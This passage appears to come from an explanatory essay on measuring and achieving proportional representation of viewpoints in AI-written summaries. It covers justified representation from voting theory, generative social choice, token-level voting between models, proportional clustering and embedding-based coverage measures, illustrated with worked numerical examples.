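Equal approval can also favour a side that is hard to please. If one side marks down any answer that mentions its opponents, the answer with the most equal approval will lean towards that side. Some participants did object to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Counting shares avoids this problem because a party can't increase its measured shortfall by complaining.

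Stray and colleagues discuss two other objections. Critics may say that treating unequal groups equally preserves existing power. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives it more influence per person than its size alone would. Critics may also say that people can approve of claims that aren't true. They reply that people object to misleading claims, so the measure should favour accuracy. The study can't test this because it covered only disputes about values.

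The balanced answers gave the two sides roughly equal space, so their success is also evidence for an equal reference on questions with two sides. This evidence is limited because a default answer won on eight of the issues. A group that belongs to neither side has no approval score, so an answer could omit it and still win.

The method could also aim for approval in proportion to the number of people on each side, which Stray and colleagues note some people may prefer. This would again require a reference distribution, and it could produce strange results. Suppose 60% of the public is on the conservative side and 40% on the liberal side, so conservative approval should be 1.5 times liberal approval. Of the eight kinds of answer in the table, the one that argues only for the conservative side comes closest, with 0.74 conservative approval and 0.48 liberal approval. Giving the liberal side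 40% of the text would at least include its arguments.

### A place for every large enough bloc

Stray and colleagues chose the two sides of each issue themselves, but suggest that future work could find them with justified representation, a principle from voting theory. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. With n voters and k places, in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter must have approved a winner.

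The candidates can also be statements in a summary. Suppose the twenty people behind the invented posts vote on which five statements to include in a summary. A bloc then needs 20/5 = 4 people.

| People | Statements they approve |
|---|---|
| 10 on the left | The same five statements about wages |
| 4 in the centre | One statement about buses |
| 4 on the right | One statement about taxes |
| 2 on the right | One statement about crime |

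Choosing the five most popular statements would fill the summary with statements about wages and leave half of the people unrepresented. Justified representation requires at least one statement about wages, the one about buses and the one about taxes. The two people concerned about crime are too few to be entitled to a statement.

A simple procedure that always satisfies the rule is to pick the statement that the most people approve, set those people aside and repeat with the rest. Here it picks a wages statement, then buses and taxes (in either order), then crime, and any statement can take the last place. If the procedure left out a bloc of four who agreed on a statement, each of its five picks must have satisfied at least four new people. The picks would then have satisfied all twenty people, so the bloc could not have been left out.

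The rule sets only a minimum, so the left is guaranteed just one of the five places even though it is half of the group. A stronger version, extended justified representation, guarantees more places to larger blocs, so the left's ten people would get at least two.

Ordinary justified representation can also be too easy to satisfy. If everyone approves "politicians should listen more", that statement alone satisfies the rule, and the other four places can go to any statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a study in which one or two popular opinions were typically enough to satisfy the rule for a list of eight, which left about three quarters of the list unconstrained. But *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) argues that the usual algorithms for satisfying the rule don't produce the perverse results that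 the rule allows.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduced balanced justified representation as a remedy. It assigns each person to one statement and gives every statement about the same number of people, so a statement that all twenty people approve can represent only four of them. In the example, it guarantees the left at least two places and the centre and right at least one each, with one place open. This is close to the source shares of 50/20/30, even though the procedure does not use information about which camp each person belongs to.

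Justified representation differs from proportional shares when the camps are not united. If two people on the left and two on the right all want the same road closed, it entitles the four of them to a place in the summary, while a count by camp would not show them as a group. But if a party has 30% of the people and they all want different things, justified representation guarantees them nothing, while a source reference would still give the party 30% of the summary.

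### Choosing questions and writing statements

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, use justified representation to audit citizens' deliberations, where hundreds of participants may propose questions but experts have time for only a few. Their score comes from the largest bloc that has a good complaint, meaning that everyone in it would get more from one of the unused questions than anyone in it gets from the chosen list:

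score = size of that bloc × k / n

A lower score is better, and a score below 1 satisfies the rule. With 200 participants and eight questions, a bloc of 25 is entitled to a place. If the largest bloc with a complaint has 15 people, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. If it has 30, the score is 1.2 and the list does not satisfy the rule.

De and colleagues applied the score to past deliberations on democratic reform and generative AI. Moderators' lists were generally less representative than lists that an algorithm chose from participants' own questions and lists that a language model wrote. Neither kind of automated list was consistently better than the other.

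The algorithm scores higher than the moderators partly because it was designed to optimise that score. The score also relies on a guess that participants prefer questions similar to their own. Software measures similarity by turning each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.

Language models can also write the statements themselves. In *Generative Social Choice*, one kind of query asks a model to predict how much each participant would agree with a new statement, and another asks it to write a statement that a particular set of participants would support. The process can find common ground that nobody had put into words. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives each statement a cost and allows for errors in the model's replies. The number of people a statement must represent rises with its cost:

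people represented = cost × n / total budget

If statements are measured by length, a 60-word statement in a 300-word summary for twenty people has to represent four of them. The space each bloc gets then depends on its size, much as it does under a source reference.

### Letting models vote on the text

In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Dominik Peters proposes applying proportional voting while a text is being written. A committee that needs a compromise document could set up one model for each member and instruct it to include that member's views. At each step, the models would vote on the next token. The voting rule would favour models that had won few earlier votes, so a group with 30% of the votes that agreed at every step would have its preferred token chosen in at least 30% of the steps.

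The same rule could change how developers train models on people's preferences. Peters imagines that 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% like them. If the majority decides each case separately, the trained model learns never to use emojis. A proportional rule that keeps track of each rater would favour emojis in about 40% of cases. With political preferences, separate majority votes could likewise remove a large minority's view from every answer.

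Peters presents this as an untested proposal and describes several obstacles. A majority could overrule a minority's model in the middle of a sentence and leave its point incoherent. A model that has lost many votes might also start to imitate the text so far instead of expressing its group's view. Winning 30% of the tokens doesn't guarantee a party 30% of the content, since those tokens could be commas and articles. Voting on whole sentences would avoid this, but two models would rarely propose the same sentence.

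*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also builds a text token by token, but its guarantee applies to the probabilities of whole statements. No group of participants could use its proportional influence to get different probabilities that all its members prefer. The guarantee holds before the program draws a statement, so the statement people read could still disappoint a large group.

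### Finding the groups in the data

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the principle to points in a space, such as people's opinions on several issues. The task is to choose a fixed number of points, called centres, that represent everyone. Suppose 10,000 people hold one position, 1,000 hold another and there are 11 centres. The larger group should get ten centres and the smaller group one. An earlier definition of fairness would also allow the reverse, because it depends only on how far people are from their nearest centre. The new definition gives more centres to larger and more tightly packed groups, and the paper proves that a choice of centres that satisfies this definition always exists.

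Stray and colleagues suggest this method for finding the sides of an issue. It would give a position a place based on whether enough people hold it rather than whether a researcher considers it reasonable. But the researcher still has to choose k, the number of places, which sets the threshold for inclusion. A position that 15% of people hold is guaranteed a place when there are seven, because one seventh is 14.3%, but not when there are two. The researcher must also decide how to measure the distance between opinions.

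### Comparing texts without naming groups

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid labels altogether by comparing the positions of human and model texts in an embedding space. They collect texts that people wrote for a task and draw a neighbourhood around each one. The radius is the same for all of them, and is the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. They then calculate two figures:

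coverage = human texts with at least one model text nearby / all human texts

in-boundary rate = model texts with at least one human text nearby / all model texts

In their example, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. Its first suggestion matches the first two human ones and its second matches the third, so its coverage is 3/4. No person suggested a lash, so only two of the model's three suggestions match a human one, and its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

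Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models' average coverage was 0.35 for uses of a rope, 0.39 for lists of unrelated words and 0.47 for Harry Potter fan fiction. A second sample of people, the same size as the models' sample, covered about 0.89 in all three tasks. The models' in-boundary rates were above 0.94, so nearly everything they wrote resembled something a person had written, but they missed much of what people write. The shortfall was largest for texts far from the centre of the human range.

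Coverage also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage for the rope task from 0.21 to 0.50. In the fan fiction task, the models wrote complete short stories, while the human texts were excerpts from a fan site. This difference may explain some of the missing features, such as sentence fragments.

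None of the three tasks was political, though Yang and colleagues suggest applying the method to written survey answers. The method could then reveal a missing argument even if no researcher had thought to create a category for it. Counts by party would not show the gap if the party's other arguments made up its full share.

The main risk is that two texts can be close in an embedding without agreeing. Four judges (two people and two language models) compared covered fan fiction passages with the nearest model texts and, on average, found the events clearly similar in 32% of pairs. The figure was 77% for short descriptions of uses for a rope. Political statements may be especially difficult. An embedding could place "rents should be capped" close to "rents should not be capped" because they share a subject and most of their words. Researchers would need to check that the distances separate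 opposing positions before using them to measure political coverage.

Even perfect embeddings would not show how often a model expresses each view. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a policy, half in favour and half against, and the comments within each side are nearly identical. A model that writes 999 comments in favour and one against would get a perfect score on both measures, but its representation gap for opponents, compared with the people's comments, would be −49.9 percentage points.
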